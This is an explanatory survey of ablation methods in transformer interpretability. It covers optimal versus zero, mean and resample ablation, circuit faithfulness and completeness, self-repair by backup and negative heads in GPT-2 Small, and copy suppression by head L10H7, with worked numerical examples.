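They prove that no other method of total ablation can give a smaller gap. They call an ablation total when the replacement value, fixed or random, is independent of the input, as it is in zero, mean and resample ablation. Suppose a method draws its replacement A at random. Since A is independent of the text, the average loss when A takes the value a is g(a). The method's gap is therefore the average of g(A) over the possible draws. No value of g is lower than g(a*), so this average is at least g(a*).

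The threshold example follows this pattern, with g(0) = 10% and g(10) = 90%. Resampling draws 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, so its gap is again 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%.

The argument requires the replacement to be independent of the text. If the replacement can depend on the text, it may take the value a mostly on texts that a happens to suit, and the loss on those texts can be lower than g(a). The proof therefore doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, where each text has its own matched text, or adding random noise to an output, where part of the original signal remains.

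The proof also helps interpret the other methods' results. Replacing a component's output with any constant, including zero, removes all the information it carried about the text. So if zero ablation does more damage than the best constant, the extra damage can't be due to missing information. Li and Janson attribute all of it to spoofing.

There is no formula for the best constant in a real transformer, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean output on the task and keeping the model's weights fixed. The mean is a natural starting point because it is the best constant when later computation is linear and the loss is squared error, though neither condition holds in the threshold example. If the search stops short of the true minimum, it overstates the gap.

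Two details of their implementation matter when comparing such numbers. They leave the first position of the text unchanged, because it always holds the same padding token and so can't distinguish one text from another. They also use a separate constant for each position, but pool the later positions because prompts differ in length. If only one prompt reached the final position, the "average" there would be that prompt's own value, and substituting it would remove no information about the prompt.

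### Six replacements compared

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers on IOI prompts in six ways. Four were zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation. The fifth replaces a component's output with its output on a counterfactual prompt, in which random, distinct names replace the originals, so that no name occurs twice and nothing indicates the answer. The sixth, counterfactual mean ablation, uses the component's average output over such prompts. They measured damage by KL divergence, which covers changes across the model's whole output distribution, not only in the choice between the two names.

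| Ablation | Average gap over all components | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

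On Li and Janson's reading, spoofing causes about two thirds of the damage that mean ablation does to the median component, and almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation. The averages differ even more than the medians, with the average optimal gap about 9% of the average mean-ablation gap and 12% of the average counterfactual gap. The largest reductions must therefore be in components with large gaps, which are the ones a researcher would choose to study. This is plausible for counterfactual ablation, because a head that passes on names will pass on the wrong ones when ablation replaces its output with its output on a prompt about other people.

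The methods differ in how they rank components as well as in scale. Zero ablation's ranking correlates with the counterfactual ranking at only 0.590, so the choice between them can considerably change which heads a researcher examines. Optimal ablation's ranking is the closest to the counterfactual one, with a correlation of 0.907. Li and Janson take this as support for optimal ablation, since they consider a well-made counterfactual the best of the earlier methods for isolating the effect of deletion. The agreement is reassuring, but it can't show which of the two methods is more accurate.

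The choice of ablation can also change where a fact seems to be located. Li and Janson gave GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They destroyed the model's information about the subject, restored the normal output of a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. An established version of this test destroys the information by adding random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower". With noise, most groups of layers seemed to contribute a little, and no group of five attention layers at the last token recovered more than 20.2%. When an optimised constant replaced the noise, one group recovered 42.6%, while groups in the middle of the network recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% under noise. A researcher who used only noise would conclude that the fact is spread over much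 of the model.

Noise also reduced the probability of the right answer less than the constant did. The average probability was 30.6% in the intact model, 12.3% after noise and 8.7% after the constant replaced the subject. Noisy vectors still depend on the original ones, so some of the subject's identity can survive.

### What the best constant leaves open

Optimal ablation reduces spoofing but can't always eliminate it. If a component always sends a strong and exact signal, as a head that always names one particular person might, every possible output may point to some specific input. No constant can then represent missing information, so even the best one passes false information to later layers. Li and Janson acknowledge this problem, which makes their gap only an upper limit on the damage from deletion.

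Training a model with dropout, which randomly sets outputs to zero, would remove the problem. The model would learn to treat zero as a sign that a component is missing, so zero ablation would properly measure the effect of deleting it. But dropout changes the model under study, whereas optimal ablation leaves the weights as they are. Dropout also encourages the model to spread each computation over many components, because any of them might drop out, and this makes each component's contribution harder to isolate.

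A more serious difficulty is that gradient descent selects a constant only for preserving the predictions, so it could find one that activates a route the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms. But Michel and colleagues could remove many heads from a translation model without noticeable harm, which weakens that argument. GPT-2 Small also has backup heads for IOI that become more active when the main name-copying heads, called name movers, are missing. A small optimal gap shows that the model can perform the task without the component's information, but the intact model may still use that information.

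The constant also depends on the task and loss, so a component has no single optimal gap. Li and Janson describe importance as a summary of many causal effects. They don't claim to have defined it, and they concede that there may be no rigorous way to prove that one summary is the correct one.

### Faithful circuits and complete circuits

The choice of replacement value matters much more when testing a circuit than when ablating a single component. Testing a circuit replaces nearly everything else in the model, so a poor value distorts many outputs instead of one.

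A circuit is faithful if the model still performs the behaviour when the experimenter replaces the activity outside the circuit. Researchers often score this with the fraction explained, where the circuit is the mechanism they keep and the damage is the fall in the logit difference. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports a median of 0.95 over 32 combinations of task and model, with a range from 0.53 to 1.25. Scores can exceed 1 because other parts of the model reduce the right answer's lead, and the ablation removes their influence. The replacement value affects both the damage with only the circuit kept and the damage with everything ablated.

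Completeness is a stronger requirement: the circuit should include everything the model uses for the behaviour. A faithful circuit can fail it. If either head A or head B is enough to carry the name, a circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful. But if the experimenter also removes A, the circuit stops working while the full model carries on with B, and this difference reveals that the circuit was missing something. Wang and colleagues turned this into a general test. For every subset K of the circuit, the circuit without K should perform about as well as the full model without K:

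incompleteness for K = | score(circuit without K) − score(full model without K) |

In a complete circuit, this difference is small for every K. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled subsets in three ways.

Senthil Kumar's circuits show how much the two properties can differ. He adds a small set of trainable weights to a model, then alternates between cutting its least important connections and training the new weights to reproduce the original predictions. On IOI, this left GPT-2 Small with 58 of its 2,041 connections between components, running through 24 heads, and an accuracy of 94%. Only 17 of those heads are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had mapped. The nine missing heads include three of the eight backup heads, perhaps because backup heads do little while the main heads work and so rank low in an intact model. Senthil Kumar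 calls the result a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction of it. The retrained model may also do the task somewhat differently from the original.

### How much the circuit scores move

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to choices that look minor, including whether the experimenter ablates whole components or single connections and what value goes in their place. They concluded that a score reflects those choices as well as the circuit, because the ablation helps determine which task the circuit has to perform.

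In IOI, for example, if the parts outside the circuit take their outputs from the same sentence with other names, they still supply the information that the sentence is about giving something to someone and that a name should come next. The circuit only has to supply the right name. If those parts output zeros, the circuit must supply all of this itself, while receiving inputs that never occurred in training. Even two counterfactual prompts can pose different tasks. Li and Janson change all the names, whereas Senthil Kumar changes only the giver's name, so the altered sentence might read "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave the apple to". Parts whose outputs depend only on which names appear in the first clause then behave almost normally.

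Li and Janson found that a known circuit can look good or poor depending on the ablation method. They compared the IOI circuit that researchers worked out by hand with circuits that an algorithm optimised for low loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% below that of the manual circuit, so the manual circuit looks nearly as good as possible. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, the algorithm found circuits with fewer connections and gaps 84–85% lower, so the manual circuit looks poor. On a second task, in which the model completes a range of years such as "from 1812 to 18" with a later year, the gap was 42% lower under optimal ablation and 70–84% lower under the others.

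Li and Janson argue that the manual circuits are based on a thorough understanding of the model and probably contain the important parts, so the methods that rate them poorly must be at fault. This is reasonable but not decisive, because the scores are supposed to help establish how good those circuits are. At 1,000 connections, the best IOI circuits had gaps 32% lower with optimal ablation than with counterfactual ablation, and 88% lower than with resampling. Some of that advantage could come from the optimised constants compensating for what the circuit lacks.

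Work from 2026 has not made the problem go away. One of Senthil Kumar's tasks is to complete a docstring, the description at the top of a Python function that lists its arguments in order. The model has to name the third of four arguments. He built and tested his circuits with counterfactual ablation, and for seven of the eight models the final circuits scored 97% or more. He then tested docstring circuits under mean ablation:

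| Model | Connections kept | Share of all connections | Accuracy under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 64 | 1.8% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 | 2.5% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 5.7% | 0.92 |

A guess among four names would be right a quarter of the time, so a score of zero means that the model consistently chose a wrong argument. The circuit that survived kept the largest share of its model's connections. That fits Senthil Kumar's suggestion that sensitivity grows with the amount ablated, though three circuits in different models can't establish it. Retraining isn't an obvious explanation for the fragility, because circuits from the original, unadapted models were similarly fragile when they left out a comparable share of the connections. Those that withstood other methods generally kept most of the model.

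Smaller interventions seem more robust. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) looked for heads in Pythia-410M, which has 384 attention heads, that respond to how often a symbol appears. Their prompts contained a total of 200 Bs and Cs in varying proportions. Changing the number of Bs from 50 to 150 shifted the model's preference between two unrelated answer words, and they searched for a set of at most 12 heads responsible for the shift. They scored each set on removal and recovery. Removal is the share of the shift that disappears when they ablate the heads. Recovery measures how closely the shift returns when the heads receive their average outputs from the opposite condition. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

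They then repeated the tests with eight ways of replacing the heads' outputs. The lowest scores were:

| Order of the letters | Lowest removal score | Lowest recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| All Cs first | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Alternating | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Every score remained well above zero, so the conclusion that these heads contribute to the shift doesn't depend on one replacement value, although the estimated size of their contribution does. Li and colleagues had set thresholds of 0.85 for removal and 0.70 for recovery. Under the least favourable method, none of the four sets reached the removal threshold, so an experimenter who used only that method would have rejected them all. The scores may have stayed above zero because the audit replaced at most 12 heads and left the rest of the model running, whereas the docstring tests replaced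 over 90% of the connections.

### One right method, or several questions?

Li and Janson argue that a component's importance should be measured by how well the model could have done the task without the information from that component. If so, optimal ablation has a strong claim to be the right method among those that remove all the information, because any other such method adds damage that the best constant would have avoided.

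They also reject the common objection that ablation puts the model in a state it would never reach by itself, because the effect of a changed value depends on how the rest of the model uses it. One can often work out a neuron's output from those of its neighbours, so changing almost any neuron alone creates an impossible combination. There is still no spoofing if later layers respond to the new value just as they did to the old one. A normal value can also mislead the model if it belongs to another text.

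An engineer who wants to make a model smaller needs to know what happens when a head is removed along with any constant vector it supplied. Zero ablation measures this, and it correctly identifies the constant head from the earlier example as vital, unless the engineer can store its vector elsewhere. To find which components distinguish Mary from John, a researcher needs a counterfactual prompt that changes the names and little else. Optimal ablation would also remove what the component contributes to recognising the sentence type. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend counterfactual prompts, although researchers have to design them for each task and may find no suitable ones for broader behaviours.

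Removal and recovery are also separate tests. Li and colleagues point out that ablating heads may change a result just by disrupting the model, and that patching heads may change it even if other components would have preserved it had those heads been ablated. In their experiments, the best heads for one test were not the best for the other. When all the Cs came first, 12 heads chosen by a simpler method scored 0.704 on removal and 0.648 on recovery, while the set chosen for both scored 0.655 and 0.759.

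Li and Janson have a good case against using zero or resample ablation to measure how much information a component provides, and their IOI results suggest that the error is often large. But they haven't shown that every ablation should measure this. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of the task, and this holds even if a researcher accepts optimal ablation, because the constant still depends on the choice of dataset and loss. Senthil Kumar claims only that his edge counts hold under counterfactual ablation, not that the circuits work when everything else is set to zero.

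The same caution applies to the fraction of a component's effect that a mechanism explains, because the damage from full ablation is the denominator. In the earlier example, full ablation caused damage of 0.10 and keeping only the mechanism left damage of 0.02, so the mechanism explained 80%. If two thirds of the 0.10 came from spoofing, as in the median IOI component under mean ablation, deletion accounts for only about 0.033 and the fraction falls to 40%. But the run that keeps only the mechanism also replaces part of the head's output, so its 0.02 may include spoofing too. If spoofing also made up two thirds of the 0.02, the fraction would remain 80%. Without a second ablation method, the experimenter can't tell which correction applies.

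## Name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small and the parts that compensate for their removal

In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads called name movers (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) perform the last step of the IOI task. To complete the sentence about Mary and John, they attend from the final "to" back to "John" and write a vector that raises the logit of "John".

Ablating the name movers reduces the lead of "John" over "Mary" by less than they contribute to it in the intact model, because heads in later layers compensate. Backup heads start to copy "John", and negative heads, which normally lower the logit of "John", lower it less. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

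Some invented numbers show how large the gap can be:

| Direct effect on the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Backup heads | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.8 |
| Negative heads | −1.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Total | 1.7 | 0.5 | −1.2 |

The name movers supplied 3.0, but ablating them costs only 1.2, because the other heads make up 1.8.

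### Who does the repair

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the repair each later component provides. Let x_c be component c's direct effect on the logit difference in the intact model, and y_c its direct effect after the ablation. Then

share of self-repair for c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i), summing over all components after the name movers

In the invented example, the negative heads' share is 1.0/1.8, or 56%. In GPT-2 Small, the two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, have a combined share of 39%.

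The denominator is the net change, so a component that does worse after the ablation gets a negative share, and the shares of the helpful ones can add up to more than 100%. The figure also depends on which heads the experimenter removes. McDougall and colleagues describe ablating all three name movers, but one of their captions mentions only those in layer 9. If only those were ablated, L10H0 would still be running and would be counted among the compensating heads.

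Backup and negative heads compensate in different ways, but both respond to the same signal. The name movers write "John" into the residual stream at the final position, and later heads compute their queries at that position from the stream. A name mover can therefore change where a later head attends.

| | When name movers predict "John" | Effect of attending to "John" | After the name movers are gone |
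|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head | attends to it more | lowers its logit | attends less, so suppresses less |
| Backup head | attends to it less | raises its logit | attends more, so copies more |

McDougall and colleagues checked this in the weights, without running the model on any sentence. Let e(a) be the vector for name a after the model's first MLP layer. A name mover that attends to a writes OV · e(a). If a later head uses this vector as its query, its attention score for name b is

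(OV · e(a))ᵀ · QK · e(b)

where OV belongs to the name mover and QK to the later head. When a and b are the same name, the name mover's output raises the score for negative heads and lowers it for backup heads.

The negative heads' behaviour is an example of copy suppression, in which a head lowers the prediction of a token that earlier layers already predict and that appears in the text. McDougall and colleagues attribute nearly all of the 39% to copy suppression, because they found that the name movers entirely control the negative heads in this task. However, they don't fully know what the later heads read. The part of the stream that points along the unembedding vector of "John" had little effect on self-repair, although it was the obvious candidate.

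### Ablating whole layers

McGrath and colleagues also found self-repair when they ablated whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top prediction. They then resample-ablated one layer, drawing the replacement from 15 other prompts in turn, and measured the direct effects of all later layers again. The compensation is the sum of the changes in those later layers' direct effects.

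For most prompts and layers, the total effect of the ablation was smaller than the layer's direct effect. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top prediction, also compensated by lowering it less when the attention layer that promoted it was ablated, much as negative heads do in IOI.

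At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the compensation for its loss explained 92% of the variance. Nearly all of that compensation came from MLP layers, though attention contributed more at earlier layers. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating one of them shows only about 30% of its direct contribution.

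Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may still have helped produce the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that training occasionally breaks a component, which would favour networks that still work without it.

They also describe two toy networks in which ablating a component has zero total effect on the output. The component outputs x, which normally equals the input u, and the network outputs y = x + f, where f is the output of a later part. In the first network, f = −x, so the later part always cancels the component, and y is 0 with or without it. In the second, f is 0 when x equals u, and u otherwise, so the later part replaces the component when it fails, and y is u with or without the component. The component's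 signal reaches the output only in the second network.

### Ablating single heads on ordinary text

A whole layer is a lot to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on general text instead. Their main experiment used Pythia-1B and a million tokens of the Pile, the dataset that its developers trained it on, and they repeated it on models of several sizes and families. They resample-ablated each head and defined

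self-repair = (change in the right token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The study focused on the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was largest, because a head usually matters on few tokens. Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete.

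Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed it. In Pythia models, the attention and MLP parts of a layer run side by side, so a head in the last layer has no other head or neuron after it that could respond. What does follow is LayerNorm, the normalisation step before the unembedding. LayerNorm divides the final vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head that points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′, and all the remaining logits grow by the factor S/S′. Rushing and Nanda derive

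change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in the head's direct effect)

For example, suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation shortens the vector so that S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = +0.30 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss.

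The type of ablation affects how often this happens. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, S fell on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of a token that the head had been supporting.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They limited each token's figure to between 0 and 100%, because the raw ratios were often too extreme to give a usable average, and they regard the result as a rough indication. Elsewhere they give 30% as a share of the self-repair instead. If a head contributes 0.5 and later parts restore 0.3, LayerNorm's share is 0.15 by the first definition and 0.09 by the second.

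Individual neurons do some of the remaining repair. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron reacts to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call the subtraction erasure and its loss after ablation anti-erasure. They found that a few neurons often account for much of an MLP layer's repair. In a Llama-7B layer with 11,008 neurons, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

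The neurons involved vary from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change a little after an ablation. These changes mostly cancel, but together they are too large to ignore, so the few neurons with the largest changes don't fully explain the layer's response.

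### Noise and its consequences

Self-repair varied widely around these averages, even for a single head. It could be almost absent on one token and larger than the head's original contribution on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with a considerable direct effect, the size of that effect had no clear relation to the damage from ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have "a single clear mechanistic explanation".

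They also doubt that models have learned to repair themselves. LayerNorm's contribution is a side effect of how the network rescales vectors, and other cases of self-repair may be side effects too. An experimenter can prevent LayerNorm's contribution by holding S at its normal value during the ablation. They also recommend avoiding zero ablation because it changes the length of the residual stream most.

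Self-repair may matter less for finding circuits than for measuring importance. A few components have far larger effects than the rest, so they often still rank at the top even when ablation considerably underestimates them. Borderline components are more likely to be misranked. If later components compensate well for the loss of one head but not for the loss of a less important one, the less important head may rank higher.

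Backup heads may also be less specialised than their name suggests. Rushing and Nanda saw them copy names on general text without any ablation. In IOI, the backup heads began to copy names when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This fits what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, which they consider speculative. It holds that many layers can do the same job and each improves on the current guess. The earliest suitable head copies the name and signals that the job is done, and if that head is missing, the next one does it. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, don't seem to benefit from self-repair, so the hypothesis can't describe every head.

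### Ablation as a dose

In the October 2026 preprint *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu dispute the claim that self-repair has no single explanation. They argue that the later components always respond in proportion to an earlier component's signal, rather than switching on when that component fails, and that ablation changes how much of the signal the later ones receive. A single ablation can't distinguish these explanations because it shows the response at only one signal strength, so the researchers varied the strength.

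In their main task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each statement was paired with one that differed only in the fact asserted and had the opposite answer. In each of four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral), they found one or two neurons that carry 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. They call these neurons the core.

Let a(x) be a core neuron's value on a statement and a(x′) its value on the partner. Their midpoint is m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2, and their difference is Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Replacing the neuron's value with v gives the dose

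λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose the neuron's activation is 1 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Then m = 2, and Δ = 2 for the true statement. For the false one, the two values swap, so Δ = −2.

| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None (1 or 3) | +1 | +1 |
| Partner's value (3 or 1) | −1 | −1 |
| Mean (2) | 0 | 0 |
| Zero (0) | +2 | −2 |

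A dose of +1 is the normal signal, 0 favours neither answer and −1 is the opposite answer's signal. Zero ablation gives +2 on the true statement, strengthening the signal it was supposed to remove. It sets the neuron to 0, which is even further from 3 than 1 is, so later layers receive an exaggerated "true" signal. They receive the same signal on the false statement, where it is badly wrong. The neuron no longer carries information about which statement the model is reading, but it still pushes towards one answer. This is the spoofing that Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to reduce.

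Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 here because the mean happens to equal the pair's midpoint. For another pair with values 2.3 and 2.5, the midpoint is 2.4 and Δ is 0.2, so the same mean of 2 gives a dose of +4. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1. A large dose isn't always a large disturbance, because doses are measured relative to the difference within a pair, which can be very small. In the second pair, a dose of +4 moves the neuron by only 0.3, from 2.3 to 2.0, whereas a dose of 0 in the first pair moves it by 1.

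The effect of resample ablation on the signal depends on which text supplies the replacement activation. If that text is another statement from the same task, the signal stays near +1 when the two statements have the same answer and moves to near −1 when they have opposite answers. An average over many draws therefore mixes runs that barely change the signal with runs that reverse it.

### A nearly straight line

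Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later components respond to the dose. They worked with directions, parts of a component that each write one fixed vector multiplied by a varying number, such as a single neuron. To measure a direction's contribution, they replaced its value with the one it takes on the partner statement and recorded how far the right verdict's lead fell. A positive contribution means that the direction supports the right verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes it. They repeated this with the core at different doses and fitted the line

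E(λ) = own + γ · λ

Here, own is a direction's contribution at a neutral dose and γ is its response to the core. A direction is a counterweight if γ is negative, because it opposes the core, and a relay if γ is positive, because it passes the core's signal on.

One neuron in Mistral has an intercept and a slope of about −0.40 each. The line puts its contribution at −0.80 in the intact model, −0.40 when the core is neutral and 0 when the core's signal is fully reversed. The neuron opposes the verdict throughout, but less as the core's signal weakens, so in a deletion experiment it would appear to repair 0.40 of the damage. This is the same behaviour as the anti-erasure that Rushing and Nanda found.

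Ahmad and colleagues counted 68 of the 81 directions after the core as following the law, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. They counted a direction if its slope was reliably different from zero, regardless of how well a straight line fit the data. The count therefore measures how many directions respond to the core, but it isn't evidence about the shape of the response. The ratio of counterweights to relays may also not be typical, because they selected directions whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

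To test the shape of the response, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the response at held-out doses of +½ and −½. The lines missed by a median of 9% of a direction's range and explained 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model. But the new doses lie between the old ones, so any smooth curve should do reasonably well. A quadratic curve and straight segments joining neighbouring measurements both fitted better than the single line. Beyond full reversal, the response levels off and the line no longer fits.

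This counts against a sudden switch at one fixed dose. It is weaker evidence about any single prompt, because every measurement is an average over hundreds of pairs. The average could rise smoothly even if a component switched on suddenly at a different dose for each pair.

Ahmad and colleagues could also partly predict the size of the slopes from the weights. Directions tended to have larger slopes when the vectors they read more closely matched the vector that the core writes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. But the match does not predict the slope's sign, and it correlated about as strongly with the direction's contribution in the intact model.

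### The dose test on name movers

The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small with the IOI task, using two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, as the core. They used 300 prompt pairs, with the two names swapped within each pair. Ten heads of the published circuit come after this core. This time, a head counted as following the law only if it had both a reliable slope and a response without strong curvature. Seven of the ten heads followed the law, all of them as counterweights.

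L10H7 had by far the steepest slope, −0.886, followed by backup head L11H2 at −0.127. Two backup heads hardly responded. The other negative head, L11H10, responded along a curve, apparently because it reads the core largely through L10H7. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled L10H7 together with the core, the curve became nearly straight. The count of seven depends on how the reference value is chosen. Under the alternative they used for the true/false task, all ten heads had reliable slopes.

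Backup heads and negative heads can both be counterweights because the slope describes only how a contribution changes. A backup head that copies "John" more as the name movers weaken has a negative slope, and so does a negative head that suppresses "John" less. The law fits both routes described by McDougall and colleagues but doesn't distinguish between them. The weights provide some independent support for those routes. How strongly a head responded correlated at 0.82 with how well its query weights matched what the core writes, but showed no such relation for its key or value weights. We would expect this if the name movers act by changing where later heads attend.

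The negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, account for about 71% of the sum of the ten slopes in one experiment and 39% of self-repair in the other. These figures aren't directly comparable. The 39% counts direct effects after an ablation and includes all later components, whereas the slopes describe total effects, so part of what L10H7 does through L11H10 may be counted twice. Any claim about the negative heads' share of the repair needs to specify the intervention and the measure.

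### Can one explanation cover all self-repair?

Ahmad and colleagues report that rescaling by the final normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited. Rescaling multiplies a direction's contribution E₀ by a factor g, so it can account for a change of at most (g − 1) · E₀. For a neuron in Qwen, g was 0.890 and E₀ was −2.86, which gives 0.31 out of an observed change of 6.94, or 4.5%. In half of the cases they checked, rescaling would have caused a change in the wrong direction. It also can't turn opposition into support, because g is always positive, but these neurons' contributions did change sign.

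The 4.5% and Rushing and Nanda's 30% come from different interventions, so they don't necessarily conflict. The audit covered three neurons, one in each of three models, and its 4.5% comes from a dose far beyond full reversal. Reversing a signal replaces one vector with another and needn't shorten the residual stream, but deleting a component often does. Ahmad and colleagues accept that LayerNorm can cause real self-repair under deletion, which is what Rushing and Nanda measured.

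That concession makes it hard to argue that self-repair has a single explanation. When an experimenter deletes a head in the last layer of Pythia-1B, no later head or neuron can compensate, yet Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair. So self-repair has at least two mechanisms, and the dose account covers only one. Ahmad and colleagues also say that their results don't rule out components that are inactive in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation.

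Their account could explain some of the noise. With a slope of −0.40, a replacement that happens to leave the dose at +1 produces no apparent repair, while one that leaves it at −1 produces an apparent repair of 0.80, although the neuron follows the same rule both times. It is unknown whether this explains the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw, because they used ordinary text, where most prompts have no natural opposite from which to calculate m and Δ. Ahmad and colleagues tested one true/false task, only at the position where the model gives its answer, and then one small circuit. They leave open whether the rule holds when a model writes longer text.

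## Head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small: how copy suppression works

In the IOI task, L10H7 lowers the logit of the correct name. If it lowered the logit of the correct token on most text, it would raise the model's loss, and training would probably have removed the behaviour. McDougall and colleagues therefore studied the head on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. They found that the head lowers the loss on average there, mainly by making the model less likely to repeat a word from earlier in the text.

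Their main example is "All's fair in love and", where the next word should be "war". Copy suppression takes three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers copy "love" from the text, so the residual stream at "and" already predicts "love".
2. L10H7 computes its query from that stream. The query matches the key at the earlier position of "love", so the head attends there.
3. The OV circuit writes a vector that points away from the unembedding vector of "love", which lowers the logit of "love".

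The head can make "war" more likely just by lowering the logit of "love", because the softmax spreads the lost probability over all the other tokens. Suppose the earlier layers give "love" 40%, "war" 30% and everything else 30%. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1, the probabilities become about 20%, 40% and 40%, and the loss on "war" falls by 0.29.

If the text did continue with "love", the same change would raise the loss by 0.71. The earlier layers gave "love" a 40% probability, but with these numbers the head lowers the average loss only if "love" comes next less than about 29% of the time. Copy suppression therefore helps when earlier layers assign too much probability to a repeated word. In OpenWebText, for example, it helps the model continue "easy-to-guess" with "passwords" instead of a second "Adobe", and "stopped cocaine and" with "alcohol" instead of a second "cocaine".

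### The completions where the head helps most

McDougall and colleagues found such examples by mean-ablating L10H7 and looking for the tokens where this raised the loss most. The top 5% of completions accounted for half of the head's loss-reducing effect. They sampled from this group and counted a completion as copy suppression if it met three conditions, one for each step:

1. A token from the context was among the model's ten most likely predictions at the input to L10H7, according to the logit lens.
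2. That token was one of the two to which the head attended most.
3. It was also one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

Eighty percent of the sampled completions met all three conditions. The conditions are fairly loose, and McDougall and colleagues give no comparison figure for other heads. The sample also includes only completions where the head helps, although it does harm on almost as many. The result shows what the head does when it is most useful, but can't establish that it does the same everywhere.

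### The direct path and the second negative head

L10H7 is in the second-to-last layer, so few later components can pass on its effect. Mean-ablating only its direct path to the output raised the average loss by 0.0102, from about 3.03, while ablating only its indirect paths raised the loss by 0.0016. An explanation of what the head writes directly to the output can therefore account for most of its effect on the loss.

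About half of the indirect effect runs through L11H10, the other negative head. In the intact model, L10H7 lowers the prediction of "love" before L11H10 computes its query, so L11H10 suppresses it less. Ablating only the indirect paths still lets L10H7 lower the logit of "love" at the output, but L11H10 receives a residual stream in which the prediction has not been lowered, so it suppresses "love" a second time.

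McDougall and colleagues tested this by leaving the connection from L10H7 to L11H10 intact and ablating the other indirect paths. The loss rose by 0.0008 instead of 0.0016, which fits the idea that double suppression causes half of the damage. To their surprise, keeping the connection had little effect on the KL divergence, so only the loss supports this account of the indirect effect. The same interaction causes self-repair when L10H7 is removed completely, because L11H10 often takes over some of the suppression.

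### What the head writes

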